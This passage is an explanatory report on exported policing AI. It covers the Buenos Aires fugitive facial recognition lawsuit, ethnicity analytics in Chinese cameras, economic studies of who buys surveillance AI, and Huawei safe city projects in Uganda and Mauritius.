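# Whose values exported policing AI serves when importing governments configure it

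## How an exported policing system is built and who sets its goals

Exported policing AI is software that a company in one country develops and a police force or security agency in another country uses to find, identify or track people. Face recognition is the best-known kind; other products search police databases, read number plates or inspect internet traffic. The product arrives with some choices already fixed, and local officials make the others, such as whom to look for, how close a match must be and which officers receive the alert. A lawsuit that began in Buenos Aires in 2020 has made an unusual number of these choices public.

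### A fugitive search in Buenos Aires

The city of Buenos Aires switched on its Fugitive Facial Recognition System on 24 April 2019. Software analysed live video from existing cameras in underground stations and streets, rotating among them 300 at a time. The city police's Urban Monitoring Centre checked the faces against CONARC, the national database of arrest warrants, and a match set off an alarm that sent officers to detain the person, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Judge declares Buenos Aires’ Fugitive Facial Recognition System Unconstitutional*. Officers on the street got the alert on their phones through a Telegram channel, according to *#ConMiCaraNo* (2019), in which the Argentine civil rights association ADC published the city's answers to its information requests.

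ADC also found the procurement file. The city had awarded the contract directly to a local company, Danaide, for $1,511,300. The specifications called for a "blacklist" of up to 100,000 faces, which the city's security ministry would supply. At the time, CONARC listed about 35,000 people.

It is less clear who wrote the matching software. The city told ADC that the product was UltraIP, developed by Danaide. But *Regulating facial recognition in Latin America* (Caeiro, 2022) reports that another ADC request confirmed that the software was of Russian origin and that Danaide was the local seller. Danaide is reportedly a partner of NtechLab, a Russian face recognition company, according to Biometric Update's *Argentine judge demands answers on how police got irregular biometrics access*. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *The Twisted Eye in the Sky Over Buenos Aires* (2023) reports that the city refused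 to tell a judge which company had provided the algorithm, and that a Danaide employee would not talk even under oath.

### Whose aims the system serves

The alignment target of an AI system is the person, group or set of values that its makers build it to serve or its users configure it to serve. Philosophers argue about whose values a system should serve, but in policing it is already hard to say whose values it does serve, because so many parties shape it.

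At least six parties had an interest in the Buenos Aires system. The developer wanted a matching program that would sell in many countries. The exporting state, apparently Russia, could have encouraged the sale or restricted it. Danaide, the vendor, had a contract to fulfil. The importing government, here a city, wanted fugitives arrested, while the police operators at the screens had their own purposes, which could vary from day to day. The people under the cameras, on a network that carries more than 1.3 million passengers a day, had no say in the settings, though most of the passers-by whom reporters questioned on the Plaza de Mayo said that cameras made them feel safer.

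All six would probably agree on catching a murderer, but they disagree about how to handle a lapsed warrant, a match on a journalist's face or an alert that is probably wrong. The system's settings determine what happens in those cases.

The exporting state's role varies. Weber (2024), in *The Global Expansion of PRC Surveillance Technology*, found that China supports such exports and has no law on who may buy surveillance technology or for what purpose, but found no unified Chinese strategy to export repression. Buyers also have their own goals. *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, says that Huawei's customers "are not blank canvases" and that their laws and institutions shape how they use what they buy.

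### Training data and search categories

The developer makes the earliest choices. To build a face recognition program, engineers collect a large set of photographs, label which ones show the same person, and adjust the software until it can distinguish photographs of the same person from photographs of different people. The program tends to make more mistakes about groups that are scarce in the photographs. Caeiro cites a 2018 study in which commercial face analysis systems misclassified women of colour most often.

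Outsiders can rarely inspect any of this. Buenos Aires told ADC that it had tested the software on a controlled group of its own staff, including police and ministry employees, with hats, glasses and beards to make the task harder. It published no error rates by sex or ethnicity. The city also pointed to an audit agreement with the University of La Plata, but it signed the agreement two years after launch, and the court held that the agreement could not replace the controls the law required. Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026) still describes the software as proprietary and without independent audits. Courts can order disclosure. MPD Argentina's *Nuevas tecnologías y derecho* (2023), a digest of rulings compiled by the country's public defenders, includes a New Jersey appeals decision that gave a robbery defendant access to the name, source code and error rates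 of the software used in the case.

The developer also decides what the software can search for besides identity. Someone labels thousands of images "beard" or "glasses", the software learns to recognize these features, and each label becomes a filter in a menu. A police force can ignore a filter but cannot easily add one that the developer never trained. Manuals and product pages list these categories, so this is one of the few early choices that outsiders sometimes see.

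Ethnicity detection came to light in 2019, when IPVM, an American firm that researches security equipment, found a camera listed on the Chinese website of Hikvision, a state-controlled manufacturer. The camera was advertised as able to analyse skin colour and ethnicity, "such as Uyghurs, Han", with a claimed accuracy of at least 90 per cent. The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim minority whom the Chinese state has interned in large numbers. Hikvision deleted the page after IPVM asked about it and declined to comment. It later told a Danish newspaper that the function "was not focused on any single ethnic group" and that a firmware update had removed it, according to Biometric Update's *Hikvision claims to have phased out minority recognition in biometric surveillance software*.

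IPVM replied that Hikvision had given no proof, and that Chinese police guidelines for face recognition include recognising Uyghurs. Later evidence supports the sceptics. In December 2022, a county in southern China awarded a contract for a Hikvision product with Uyghur detection in its "Standard Configuration", The China Project reported in *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023). Rollet and Kashga (2023) report in *China* that a Hikvision software guide still listed the attribute "are they an ethnic minority" in October 2023, and that it too disappeared after IPVM asked about it.

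Those findings concern a Chinese web page, a Chinese county and a guide with a Chinese-language label. None shows a Hikvision camera detecting Uyghurs outside China. This gap in the evidence matters because Hikvision supplies 155 countries, according to *Surveillance Tech Series* (Setiwaldi, 2023), a briefing for a Uyghur advocacy group.

For Dahua, another large Chinese manufacturer, the evidence does cover sales abroad. In *Dahua Race and Skin Color Analytic Cameras*, Maye and Rollet identified four camera models whose specifications mention "race", "skin color" and "Xinjiang/Tibet" facial attributes. IPVM then found Dahua selling cameras with skin colour analytics in Europe. VOA reported the finding in *Chinese surveillance firm selling cameras with 'skin color analytics'* (2023), and said that Dahua's technical guide sorted people into yellow, black and white. The company called the function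 a "basic feature of a smart security solution". It has also defended software that infers personal attributes more generally, saying it brings "great value" to contactless access and secure payment.

Researchers have documented a skin colour category in products on sale in Europe, but Uyghur detection only in products for China. Almost all of this evidence comes from one firm, IPVM, though much of what it found was the companies' own paperwork. The categories can be traced to Chinese police video standards. Hikvision and Dahua helped write these standards, which cover skin colour, according to a summary on the page of IPVM's *Dahua Now Admits Bus Fever Screening Ineffective*. A European shop owner who buys such a camera gets a racial filter they probably never asked for.

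### The match threshold

A police camera runs a one-to-many search, which compares each passing face with every face on a watchlist, whereas unlocking a phone is a one-to-one comparison with the owner's face. The software turns each face into a list of numbers and measures how close two lists are, which gives a similarity score. Because the score is a matter of degree, someone has to pick the match threshold, the score above which the software reports a possible match.

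In this example, five people walk past a camera, and only two of them, Ana and Bruno, are on the watchlist. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 1. Each is the person's best score against any photograph on the list.

| Person | On the watchlist? | Best score | Alert at 0.70? | Alert at 0.80? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | 0.91 | Yes | Yes |
| Bruno | Yes, with an old photograph | 0.72 | Yes | No |
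| Carla | No, but she resembles Ana | 0.78 | Yes | No |
| Diego | No | 0.55 | No | No |
| Elena | No | 0.40 | No | No |

The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for people on the list that return the right person above the threshold. At 0.70 it is two out of two, or 100 per cent. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not on the list that still return a candidate. At 0.70 it is one out of three, because police stop Carla. At 0.80 police would stop neither Carla nor Bruno, and the true positive rate would drop to 50 per cent. No threshold can identify Bruno without also flagging Carla, because her score is higher than his. Whoever sets the threshold is therefore deciding how many people who are not on the list police should stop for each listed person they find, and no engineering test can settle that choice.

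The tradeoff between catching wanted people and avoiding false alerts is worse in large crowds. If 100,000 people pass and ten of them are wanted, a system with a true positive rate of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent would give police nine correct alerts and about a hundred wrong ones. A seller could still call that system 90 per cent accurate because it identifies nine of the ten wanted people.

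Developers usually recommend a threshold, vendors may adjust it at installation, and the police can normally change it afterwards. In Buenos Aires, the city told ADC that alerts required a high biometric match percentage but would not say what it was. The city also said the system was right more than 90 per cent of the time, which ADC could not check. According to Caeiro, the developer claimed 80 per cent. Both figures are hard to interpret unless the reader knows which rate each one describes.

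### The watchlist and the databases behind it

The importing government nearly always draws up the watchlist, and most of the known mistakes in Buenos Aires began there. In its first six weeks the system identified 595 people. For 263 of them, or 44 per cent, the warrant was no longer in force, but a court had failed to remove it from CONARC, the national warrant database. Another five alerts concerned people who were not in CONARC. Human Rights Watch's *Argentina* (2020) reported that the city was also loading the images and identities of children with open warrants into the system, despite significant errors in the database and a higher risk of false matches for young faces.

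Police held Guillermo Ibarrola for six days over an armed robbery in a city he had never visited. The software had matched his face correctly, but someone had entered his identity number in the file in place of that of another man with the same name. The table above would count this match as a true positive, so testing the software's accuracy would not have revealed the error.

The courts did not accept that distinction as a defence for the city. Two judges in turn held that faults in CONARC did not excuse the face recognition system, which had to be understood as a whole. Their rulings concerned the city, and neither judge decided what Danaide or the developer owed anyone. Still, the same reasoning would also weaken a developer's defence that its own component worked.

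By law, the system could search only for people on CONARC or named in a court order, but court-appointed experts found 15,459 people in it who were not on CONARC. The system's photographs and biometric data came from the national identity registry. The city had sent the registry 9,900,282 requests, though CONARC had only about 40,000 entries by then. The requests covered 7.5 million people, according to *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires confirmed* (2023) by CELS, a human rights organisation that was a party to the case. The vice president's data came up 226 times. Marcelo D'Alessandro, then security minister, said the requests were for identity checks, at football grounds for example, and that the police did not search for anyone by face without a court order. The judge could prove that the city made the requests, but not what it did with the data. The 15,459 extra entries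 are stronger evidence because the experts found them in the system and city police signed the report.

Some developers also supply the database of faces that police search. Argentina's national security ministry bought a licence in October 2025 from Clearview AI, an American company whose product searches more than 70 billion images gathered from the web. Amnesty International puts the price at $33,500. The ministry chooses which photographs to identify, but it can find only people whose images Clearview has collected.

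### Access, retention and updates

The importing government formally decides who may use a system and how long it keeps the records, but in practice whoever holds an administrator's password makes these choices. Buenos Aires told ADC that only staff of the monitoring centre had access and that it destroyed each file once the court order lapsed. The experts counted 17 administrator accounts, at least six of which they could not tie to a real person. Somebody had also deleted 356 records by hand, together with the logs, so nobody can now tell whom the police were looking for in those cases or why. A prosecutor who investigated the registry requests found no record that the city had destroyed that data, which its agreement with the registry required it to do. Most of this was established only through a court-ordered search of the ministry's computers.

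Updates and maintenance let the developer and vendor influence the system after the sale. If Hikvision did remove minority recognition through a firmware update, a developer can withdraw a function from cameras it has already sold, and could add one the same way. Outsiders would not notice either change unless the company announced it or someone tested for it. A buyer who dislikes a change has limited power to object because high replacement costs can lock a country in, as CSIS notes of Huawei's customers.

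A court order has kept the Buenos Aires system off since April 2022. The appeals court set three conditions for a restart: working oversight bodies, an investigation of whether the software affects some groups differently, and public information about how it operates. The oversight commission was still not in place in 2026, according to JURIST's *Amnesty International decries Argentina’s expanding AI surveillance as tool of social control*. The conditions bind the city but not Danaide or the company that wrote the algorithm, although the investigation will be hard to carry out without the developer's help.

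## Which governments buy surveillance AI, and from whom

Buenos Aires was only one buyer of surveillance AI, and its product was apparently Russian. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by four economists including Beraja and Kao, gives the broadest count of who buys the technology from whom. Its April 2025 version lists 1,636 deals between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries from 2008 to 2021. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

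### Counting the deals

Customs statistics have no code for AI, so the economists built their list of deals from public announcements. They started with the 1,300 sources behind a 2019 report on AI surveillance by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Software extracted the seller, the two countries and the year from each source, and a research assistant confirmed that 313 of the sources described real deals. The economists then searched the websites and press coverage of every company in the report, and of the 2,878 surveillance AI companies in a financial database.

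The resulting category is wide, and its examples include a Huawei safe city system in Laos, Bosch security equipment for a bridge between Hong Kong and Macau, and an Israeli product that helped Brazil's federal police seize drug smugglers' assets. "Surveillance AI" therefore fits better than "facial recognition AI", the name used in an earlier version with the same totals (Beraja and colleagues, 2023). Some of the buyers are private companies. The economists know the price of only about 5 per cent of deals, so a contract for one bridge can count as much as one for a whole city's camera network.

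A list of announcements also misses the sales that companies keep quiet. Firms do publicise some sales that could embarrass them. The economists found an American press release about a sale to Kuwait and a Chinese one about a sale to Saudi Arabia. They also repeated their comparisons of China with other exporters after removing the United States, in case American firms hide more sales, and got very similar results. That check would not account for hidden sales by firms in Israel or Europe.

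### China's lead and its customers

China exports a lot of everything, so a large number of AI deals would mean little by itself. The economists therefore compared surveillance AI with other frontier technologies, such as robots, drones and genomics products, using 16 product codes in United Nations trade data. They estimated this equation:

trade = β0 + β1 × China + β2 × AI + β3 × (China and AI) + controls

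"Trade" is 1 if one country sold another any of a given type of product, and 0 otherwise. The controls include both countries' GDP and the distance between them. The important number is β3, the difference between two gaps. Suppose China sold robots to 80 per cent of possible customers and a comparable exporter sold them to 70 per cent, while the figures for surveillance AI were 50 and 10 per cent. China's lead would be 10 points in robots and 40 points in surveillance AI, so β3 would be 30 points.

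To study buyers, the economists replaced "China" in the equation with the importer's political system. They used Polity, an index of how democratic a country is, and classed countries scoring below 7 as autocracies or weak democracies. The table gives their main estimates before adding extra controls. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error is hard to distinguish from zero.

| What the estimate compares | Percentage points | Standard error |
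|---|---|---|
| China's lead over other exporters, in AI relative to other frontier technology | 47.4 | 3.0 |
| AI imports from all countries, less democratic buyers relative to mature democracies | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| The same, for imports from China | 22.2 | 10.3 |
| The same, for imports from the United States | −1.5 | 7.7 |
| Chance of buying from China in a year of higher unrest, less democratic buyers | 7.3 | 4.1 |
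| The same, for mature democracies | −5.5 | 4.9 |

China's export advantage is the firmest of these results. The next largest, that of the United States, is more than 10 points lower. The economists trace part of China's advantage to police demand at home. In earlier work they found that Chinese companies with public security contracts gained access to government data, such as street camera video, and became more likely to export. A foreign buyer may therefore get a product with features first developed for the Chinese police, such as the skin colour categories in Dahua's cameras.

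At a given GDP and distance, less democratic countries and mature democracies were about equally likely to buy surveillance AI. Less democratic countries import less of the other frontier technologies than mature democracies do, by 3.8 points. But they import more surveillance AI relative to those technologies, by 3.3 points, so the two differences nearly cancel. In raw numbers mature democracies bought more, averaging 18.2 deals each against 8.5 for less democratic countries.

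Autocracies and weak democracies differ from mature democracies more clearly in whom they buy from. The 2023 version reports that autocracies and weak democracies accounted for 44 per cent of China's deals and 24 per cent of America's. Most of China's deals were still with mature democracies, which are richer and trade more.

The 2023 abstract of the working paper by Beraja and colleagues states that imports from the United States show no political bias. The 2025 abstract omits that statement and adds a broader claim that less democratic countries favour surveillance AI in general. The body of the 2025 version still reports the finding about American imports, with the same estimate of −1.5 points.

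### Purchases in years of unrest

The economists measured unrest using GDELT, a database that sorts news reports into types of event. They counted 18.4 million events, ranging from mass violence and protests to "demands" and "disapproval". An autocracy or weak democracy was 7.3 percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in a year when its unrest was one standard deviation higher. The estimate rose to between 9.4 and 9.7 points when they controlled for national trends, total trade and GDP. They found no such pattern for other frontier technologies or in mature democracies.

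Purchases did not rise before the unrest, and the economists take this as a sign that unrest causes the purchases. That is plausible, but yearly data cannot show which came first within a year. The economists report no significant link between unrest and purchases from the United States, but that estimate is also positive, and it is too imprecise (11.0 points, with a standard error of 15.2) to establish a difference from China.

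Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, those that bought more surveillance AI from China during high unrest saw a larger decline in the quality of their elections. The decline is the change in a country's average score between the start and end of the period, on an index that covers harassment of the opposition, media bias, violence and election monitoring. One standard deviation more purchases was associated with a fall of 0.56 on the index, which has a standard deviation of 0.7 across countries.

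The economists suggest that the purchases and the decline in elections may be "joint outcomes" of a government's move towards tighter control. They do not claim that the technology damaged the elections, and this design does not show that it did. Two other results support their reading. Less democratic governments also bought more Chinese weapons in years of unrest, and purchases of American surveillance AI during unrest were associated with a similar, though less certain, decline in elections (−0.67, with a standard error of 0.36).

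Even the correlation is fragile. When the economists kept only smart city deals, in which the government is explicitly the buyer, the estimate shrank to −0.21 with a standard error of 0.24, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also report that one of 21 heavy importers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 light importers, but they warn that the sample is small.

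### Why buyers choose Chinese systems

One explanation is that China pushes the technology on other governments for strategic reasons. Beraja and colleagues could not test whether Beijing subsidises exports to autocracies. *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (Greitens, 2020) provides some evidence of a push, using a dataset built from company, government and media reports in four languages. Greitens counted only platforms that combine data from many sources for a police command centre, which excluded cities that had only bought Hikvision cameras. At least 80 countries adopted a Chinese platform between 2008 and 2019, and countries of strategic importance to China were more likely to do so.

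Countries with high crime rates were also more likely to adopt these systems, which points to demand from buyers. The level of democracy had little to do with adoption. Greitens found such projects in France and Germany as well as in Laos and Saudi Arabia. The officials who choose these systems are often mayors, provincial governors or heads of public safety departments, and they may need results before the next election. Chinese packages suit these officials because they are quick to set up.

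The packages may not reduce crime. Huawei projected a 15 per cent fall in violent crime in Pakistan's cities, but crime in Islamabad fell in 2016 and was up by 33 per cent at the end of 2018, according to a press report cited in *The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa* (Gagliardone, 2020). Officials can buy a system sincerely hoping to reduce crime and be disappointed, but they can also cite crime when they have other uses in mind, and a correlation with crime rates cannot separate the two motives.

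Gagliardone goes further than Greitens, arguing that African governments largely shape what they get from China. Chinese loans for communications followed African leaders' requests, and Chinese officials avoided presenting their own internet as a model, although Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese telecommunications company, advertised their systems as tools of centralised control. The best example is Ethiopia, which received $3.16 billion of the $6.77 billion that China lent for African communications projects between 2000 and 2016. Ethiopia built its network with Chinese money, but the US National Security Agency had trained Ethiopian intelligence services to tap online communications. The government also bought spyware from a firm based first in Britain and then in Germany, and hired an Italian firm to obtain the communications of journalists and opposition leaders abroad.

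The Ethiopian case is strong evidence against the idea that Beijing designs the surveillance and African countries merely receive it. It is weaker evidence that Chinese support is harmless, since a seller that adapts to its customer's wishes serves the aims of whoever signs the contract. Gagliardone notes that the loans strengthened governments relative to private companies and civil society, even in democracies.

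Aid and loans can help to close a particular deal, but they do not seem to explain why China's customers for surveillance AI are less democratic than America's. In 2018 the Philippines agreed to a 12,000-camera system from Huawei and a Chinese construction company, and a Chinese state bank was to lend about 94 per cent of the cost, according to Greitens. But when Beraja and colleagues added Chinese aid to their equation, it did not predict purchases of surveillance AI, and the estimate for less democratic buyers fell only from 22.2 to 21.8 points.

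The evidence does not support the remaining explanation, that Western companies avoid autocracies and leave the market to China. Three of the 23 American companies in the trade study, IBM, Microsoft and Google, had announced limits on such sales, the first in 2018. If these bans explained the pattern, American exports should have looked more like China's before then, but they leaned further towards mature democracies, by 23 points. Western companies also sell to some repressive governments, as the Ethiopian purchases show. A commentary in War on the Rocks, an American foreign policy outlet, argued on similar grounds that export restrictions should cover democratic suppliers as well as China.

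Demand from buyers has the best support of the four explanations, though the evidence is mostly correlations and case studies. It is also compatible with a push from China, since a government that wants cameras still has to choose a supplier, and price and credit affect that choice.

### Whether Huawei equipment increases repression

If buyers' aims decide how they use a system, the same equipment should have different effects under different governments. Carter and Carter's *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025) tested this with 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries, worth about $1.6 billion, between 2000 and 2017. Larger countries, poorer countries and those with more Chinese aid were more likely to receive projects, but autocracies were not, once the study controlled for other factors. That fits Greitens's finding better than the trade study's, perhaps because most of Huawei's projects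 were general telecommunications. In Africa alone, however, autocracies received 81 per cent of transfers, according to an abstract also titled *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*.

Carter and Carter estimated effects with generalized synthetic control. For each recipient, they predicted how repression would have developed without the equipment, using data from countries of the same political type that got no Huawei projects. They fitted the prediction to at least five years of data from before the transfer, and counted the later gap between actual and predicted repression as the effect. They measured repression with expert ratings from V-Dem, a research project on democracy.

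The table shows the average effects of transfers worth at least $250,000, with standard errors in brackets. For scale, the average autocracy and the average democracy differ by 2.2 points on internet filtering.

| Form of repression | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Internet filtering | 0.28 (0.09) | 0.14 (0.06) |
| Internet shutdowns | 0.32 (0.08) | −0.12 (0.11) |
| Social media monitoring | 0.28 (0.12) | 0.21 (0.11) |
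| Arrests for online content | 0.19 (0.06) | −0.09 (0.15) |

In autocracies, all four forms of repression increased, and larger transfers generally had larger effects. Carter and Carter estimate that arrests rose by about 10 per cent of the gap between autocracies and democracies, and the other three measures by 20 to 25 per cent. They conclude that transfers had no clear or consistent effect in democracies. Their table supports this for shutdowns and arrests. But the estimated effect on monitoring in democracies is three quarters of that in autocracies, and neither estimate is precise, so the study does not establish that democratic institutions prevent this kind of surveillance.

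Chinese aid and weapons had no similar effect on the ratings, which suggests that experts were not simply assuming that repression had increased wherever they saw a large Chinese presence. Ordinary growth in internet access did not explain the results either. A harder problem, which Beraja and colleagues raise about elections, is that a ruler who decides to crack down may order the equipment and tighten censorship as parts of the same plan. A prediction based on earlier years would miss that decision, so the estimated effect of Huawei would include some repression that the ruler would have carried out anyway.

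In democracies, Carter and Carter found that an active civil society, working courts and a free press appeared to offer protection. In Costa Rica, the fourth-largest recipient, for example, the president created a data unit in 2018 that gathered confidential personal information from other government bodies. Prosecutors raided the presidential offices in 2020, the legislature held hearings, and the president closed the unit.

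All four measures concern the internet, so the study provides little evidence about cameras and face recognition on the street. It also cannot show which equipment did the damage. Huawei's contracts are often secret, so Carter and Carter had to use each project's price as a stand-in for what it contained, which means a police command centre and a rural phone network of the same value look identical in their data.

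## Huawei police cameras in Uganda, Mauritius and Serbia

The governments of Uganda, Mauritius and Serbia each bought a Huawei safe city system, a package of cameras, analysis software and a police command centre, and presented it as a way to fight crime. Ugandan police have since used their cameras to trace protesters. Mauritius plans to use its cameras to catch drivers who speed or hold a phone. Serbia's government twice proposed and then withdrew a law that would have allowed live face recognition in the streets.

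### Spending and loans in eleven African countries

The broadest survey of these systems in Africa is *Smart City Surveillance in Africa*, a March 2026 report from the Institute of Development Studies (IDS) in Britain. Tony Roberts and Wairagala Wakabi edited the report, which was written by researchers from the African Digital Rights Network, a group of activists, analysts and academics. It covers how eleven countries bought, regulated and used cameras that recognise faces or number plates in public: Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe.

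IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026), which carries the institute's announcement, puts total spending at $2 billion or more. The researchers call this a minimum because they had no figures for two countries and only incomplete public accounts for the other nine. Nigeria (over $470 million), Mauritius ($456 million) and Kenya ($219 million) make up more than half the total. Mauritius has only about 1.3 million people, so it spent roughly $350 per person, compared with about $2 in Nigeria.

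The Mauritian figure equals the sum of two 20-year leases, for $410 million and $46 million, that the Mauritian police signed in December 2017. The institute presents it as money already spent, which is probably wrong. AidData's *China Eximbank provides $73.7 million preferential buyer’s credit for Safe City Project*, an entry in an American database of Chinese lending, gives the lease terms. Even if the fees began on the day of signing, Mauritius would have paid no more than about $200 million by March 2026.

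The ranking is also uncertain. An earlier IDS study of five countries, described in *Safety and regulating risks who is safe in safe cities*, put Zambia's spending above $250 million, which would place it ahead of Kenya. The $2 billion is best read as a rough total of what these governments have committed, and it leaves out a good deal of spending.

Nyabiage's *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa* reports that Chinese companies supplied equipment to all eleven countries, and Chinese banks often lent the money to pay for it. Many of the loans are tied, meaning the borrower must spend them on goods and services from the lender's country. In the researchers' example, given in Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026), China Eximbank, a state bank that finances exports, might lend a government $250 million on condition that it buys cameras from Hikvision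 and a command centre that Huawei or ZTE builds and services. The researchers describe the loans as "conditional on the purchase of Chinese technology and services", as quoted in Rest of World's *Africa pours $2 billion into controversial Chinese surveillance tech* (2026).

Like Chinese lenders, Western export credit agencies tie loans to purchases from companies at home. In either case, a government that accepts the money can no longer hold an open tender, even though Israeli, South Korean and American firms also sell surveillance equipment in Africa. It may also find it hard to switch vendors later. Wakabi argues in *AI*, an April 2026 CIVICUS interview, that the loans make the systems affordable at first but leave governments dependent on the vendor for maintenance, management and upgrades.

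This complicates Gagliardone's argument that African governments largely shape what they get from China. DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023) accepts that African leaders choose these systems for their own reasons, including price and local security threats, but says that accounts of African agency that leave out the obstacles to it "only romanticize African volition". A tied loan is one such obstacle, because it prevents a government from choosing the supplier, even though the government still decides whether to buy cameras and how to use them.

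### What comes in a Huawei safe city

The product is much the same everywhere. *Smart Cities and Democratic Vulnerabilities* (Kerley, 2022) lists command centres, cameras, video analysis, face and number plate recognition, and crowd monitoring among its usual parts. Huawei says it has installed the system in 230 cities in more than 90 countries and regions. Jili (2022) writes in *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa* that promoters of the smart city treat it as a model that can be moved between political systems.

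Huawei's *Safe Mauritius, the Inspiration for Heaven* describes "one pool" of data that holds video, images, voice recordings and structured data, such as names and plate numbers. Pooling matters more to the person on the street than the number of cameras does. A camera on its own shows that somebody stood at a corner at noon. Once the police can search video alongside other records, they may be able to identify that person and follow them to the next corner. The buyer decides which databases go into the pool, but Huawei built the pool and advertised it.

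Huawei does not always supply the recognition software. In Naypyidaw, the capital of Myanmar, authorities installed 335 Huawei cameras as part of a system that scans faces and number plates and alerts officials to people on a wanted list. Huawei said it did not provide the recognition technology. Privacy International's *Mapping Huawei’s Smart Cities creep* argues that the AI would be useless without the cameras. The judges in Buenos Aires reasoned similarly about the city's software and the faulty database behind it.

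### Uganda

Uganda contracted Huawei in 2018 to put cameras in all major cities and on all highways, according to CHRGJ, a human rights centre at New York University. The price was $126 million. By 2019 Kampala, the capital, had about 2,500 cameras, according to Techpoint Africa's *Uganda installs CCTV*.

President Yoweri Museveni called for street cameras soon after gunmen killed a senior police officer, Andrew Felix Kaweesi, in Kampala in March 2017. Police told Reuters that the system would cut spiralling violent crime, in a story the South China Morning Post ran as *Uganda spends US$126 million on surveillance system with facial recognition from Huawei*. Museveni had ruled since 1986 and was likely to run again in 2021. The Forum for Democratic Change, an opposition party, called the cameras "just a tool to track us, hunt us and persecute us", according to Biometric Update's *Uganda invests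 $126M in CCTV with facial biometrics from Huawei*.

In November 2020, Ugandan police arrested the opposition candidate Bobi Wine during the presidential campaign. Protests broke out, and more than 50 people died, many of them shot by security forces. Police later said they had used the camera network to trace suspects, and they made hundreds of arrests.

The police would describe this as ordinary detective work, since some of the protesters had burned tyres, blocked roads and attacked people. Cameras can help police find someone who threw a stone at a car, but the footage also shows everyone who walked past, and the police choose whom to look for. Wakabi told CIVICUS that the Ugandan authorities use the system to identify activists, government critics, opposition leaders and protesters, and continue to monitor them after protests end. He gave no individual cases in that interview. The police's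 statements are better evidence that they used the cameras after a protest, but they don't show how many of the people arrested had been violent, or how often the police identified people by face recognition rather than by watching recordings.

No judge oversees police use of the cameras, according to CHRGJ. Ugandans must also register their SIM cards with biometric data linked to the national identity system, as Biometric Update's *Fresh concerns over impact of Uganda’s expanding digital surveillance* describes. A camera network connected to that system could identify people in a crowd even if they were not on a watchlist. It is unclear whether Uganda has connected the two, but it already holds much of the data it would need. State surveillance "continued to expand significantly" in 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Uganda* (2026).

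In August 2019 Joe Parkinson, Nicholas Bariyo and Josh Chin alleged in the *Wall Street Journal* that Huawei technicians had helped Ugandan officials spy on Bobi Wine. According to the newspaper, a police cyber unit asked Huawei employees for help after failing to get into his encrypted messages. The employees used spyware to enter a WhatsApp group that he ran, and the authorities then stopped his planned rallies and arrested him with dozens of supporters.

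Huawei rejected the story completely. It said an internal investigation had found that its employees had done none of this, and that it had neither the contracts nor the ability to do it. The reporters relied heavily on unnamed security officials. They found no evidence that Huawei's executives in China knew of or approved the work, or that the company's equipment made the spying easier.

The allegation is about phones, so it doesn't prove what happened with the cameras, but it does matter for who is responsible. A company that only sells cameras can say that the police chose the targets, but not if its employees work in police headquarters and break into a politician's messages on request, regardless of what head office knew. Huawei denies that this happened, and no court has tested either account.

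### Mauritius

Huawei sent the government of Mauritius an unsolicited bid for a safe city project in early 2015, according to *Is Digitalization Endangering Democracy in Mauritius?* (Kasenally, 2022). The government announced the project in 2016, during a budget discussion in parliament. It then waived the competitive bidding requirement and chose Mauritius Telecom, a partly state-owned company, to run the system. In this case, the seller proposed the system before any public tender, though the government could have refused.

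The money moves through two layers of contract, and this has confused accounts of the price. The police lease the system from Mauritius Telecom, which in turn bought it from Huawei. AidData gives the terms of the police leases, before tax:

| What the police lease | Total over the lease | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and command centre | $410 million | $13 million in advance, $16.6 million a year for seven years, then $21.6 million a year for 13 years |
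| Steel poles for the cameras | $9.3 million | $714,000 a year for 12 years, then $95,000 a year |
| Radio system | $46 million | About $2.3 million a year for 20 years |

Kasenally writes that a loan from China Eximbank financed the whole project, whose cost she puts at $455 million. AidData records a state-guaranteed loan of only $73.7 million, which the bank made to Mauritius Telecom in April 2018 to cover part of its contract with Huawei. The loan carries 2 per cent interest and is repayable over 20 years, with no repayments due in the first seven. AidData calculates a grant element of 56 per cent, which means that the repayments, discounted to their value at the time of the loan, are worth 44 per cent of the sum borrowed. Most of the $465 million is rent that the police owe Mauritius Telecom. AidData gives no price for the Huawei contract, so it is unclear how much of that rent covers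 the Chinese equipment.

In Mauritius, state auditors could not see the full lease contracts, although the constitution gives the Director of Audit access to all records that relate to public accounts. When the National Audit Office asked for them, the police cited non-disclosure clauses and showed only extracts. The office replied that the constitutionality of such clauses "is questionable", and L'Express reported its criticism in *Rapport de l'Audit- Safe City* (2021). The police had agreed to the secrecy with a company in which the state holds shares, so it cannot all be attributed to Huawei.

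The plan called for 4,000 cameras that could recognise faces and number plates, along with a central command centre, seven smaller ones and 4,500 smartphones. In January 2021, a year and a half after installation was due to finish, workers had fitted smart cameras at only 756 of 2,000 video surveillance sites and completed one of the seven smaller centres. AidData attributes the delay partly to a shortage of suitable poles and to cameras whose serial numbers did not match the specifications. Kasenally reports that 2,760 cameras were working by late 2022.

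It is also unclear who holds the footage. The government has said the police have custody. But police officers testified in a court case that Mauritius Telecom held the data, and the company then announced that it was at the Government Online Centre, a public body under the technology ministry. A citizen who wanted a recording deleted, or a defendant who wanted to obtain one, would need to know which of the three to ask.

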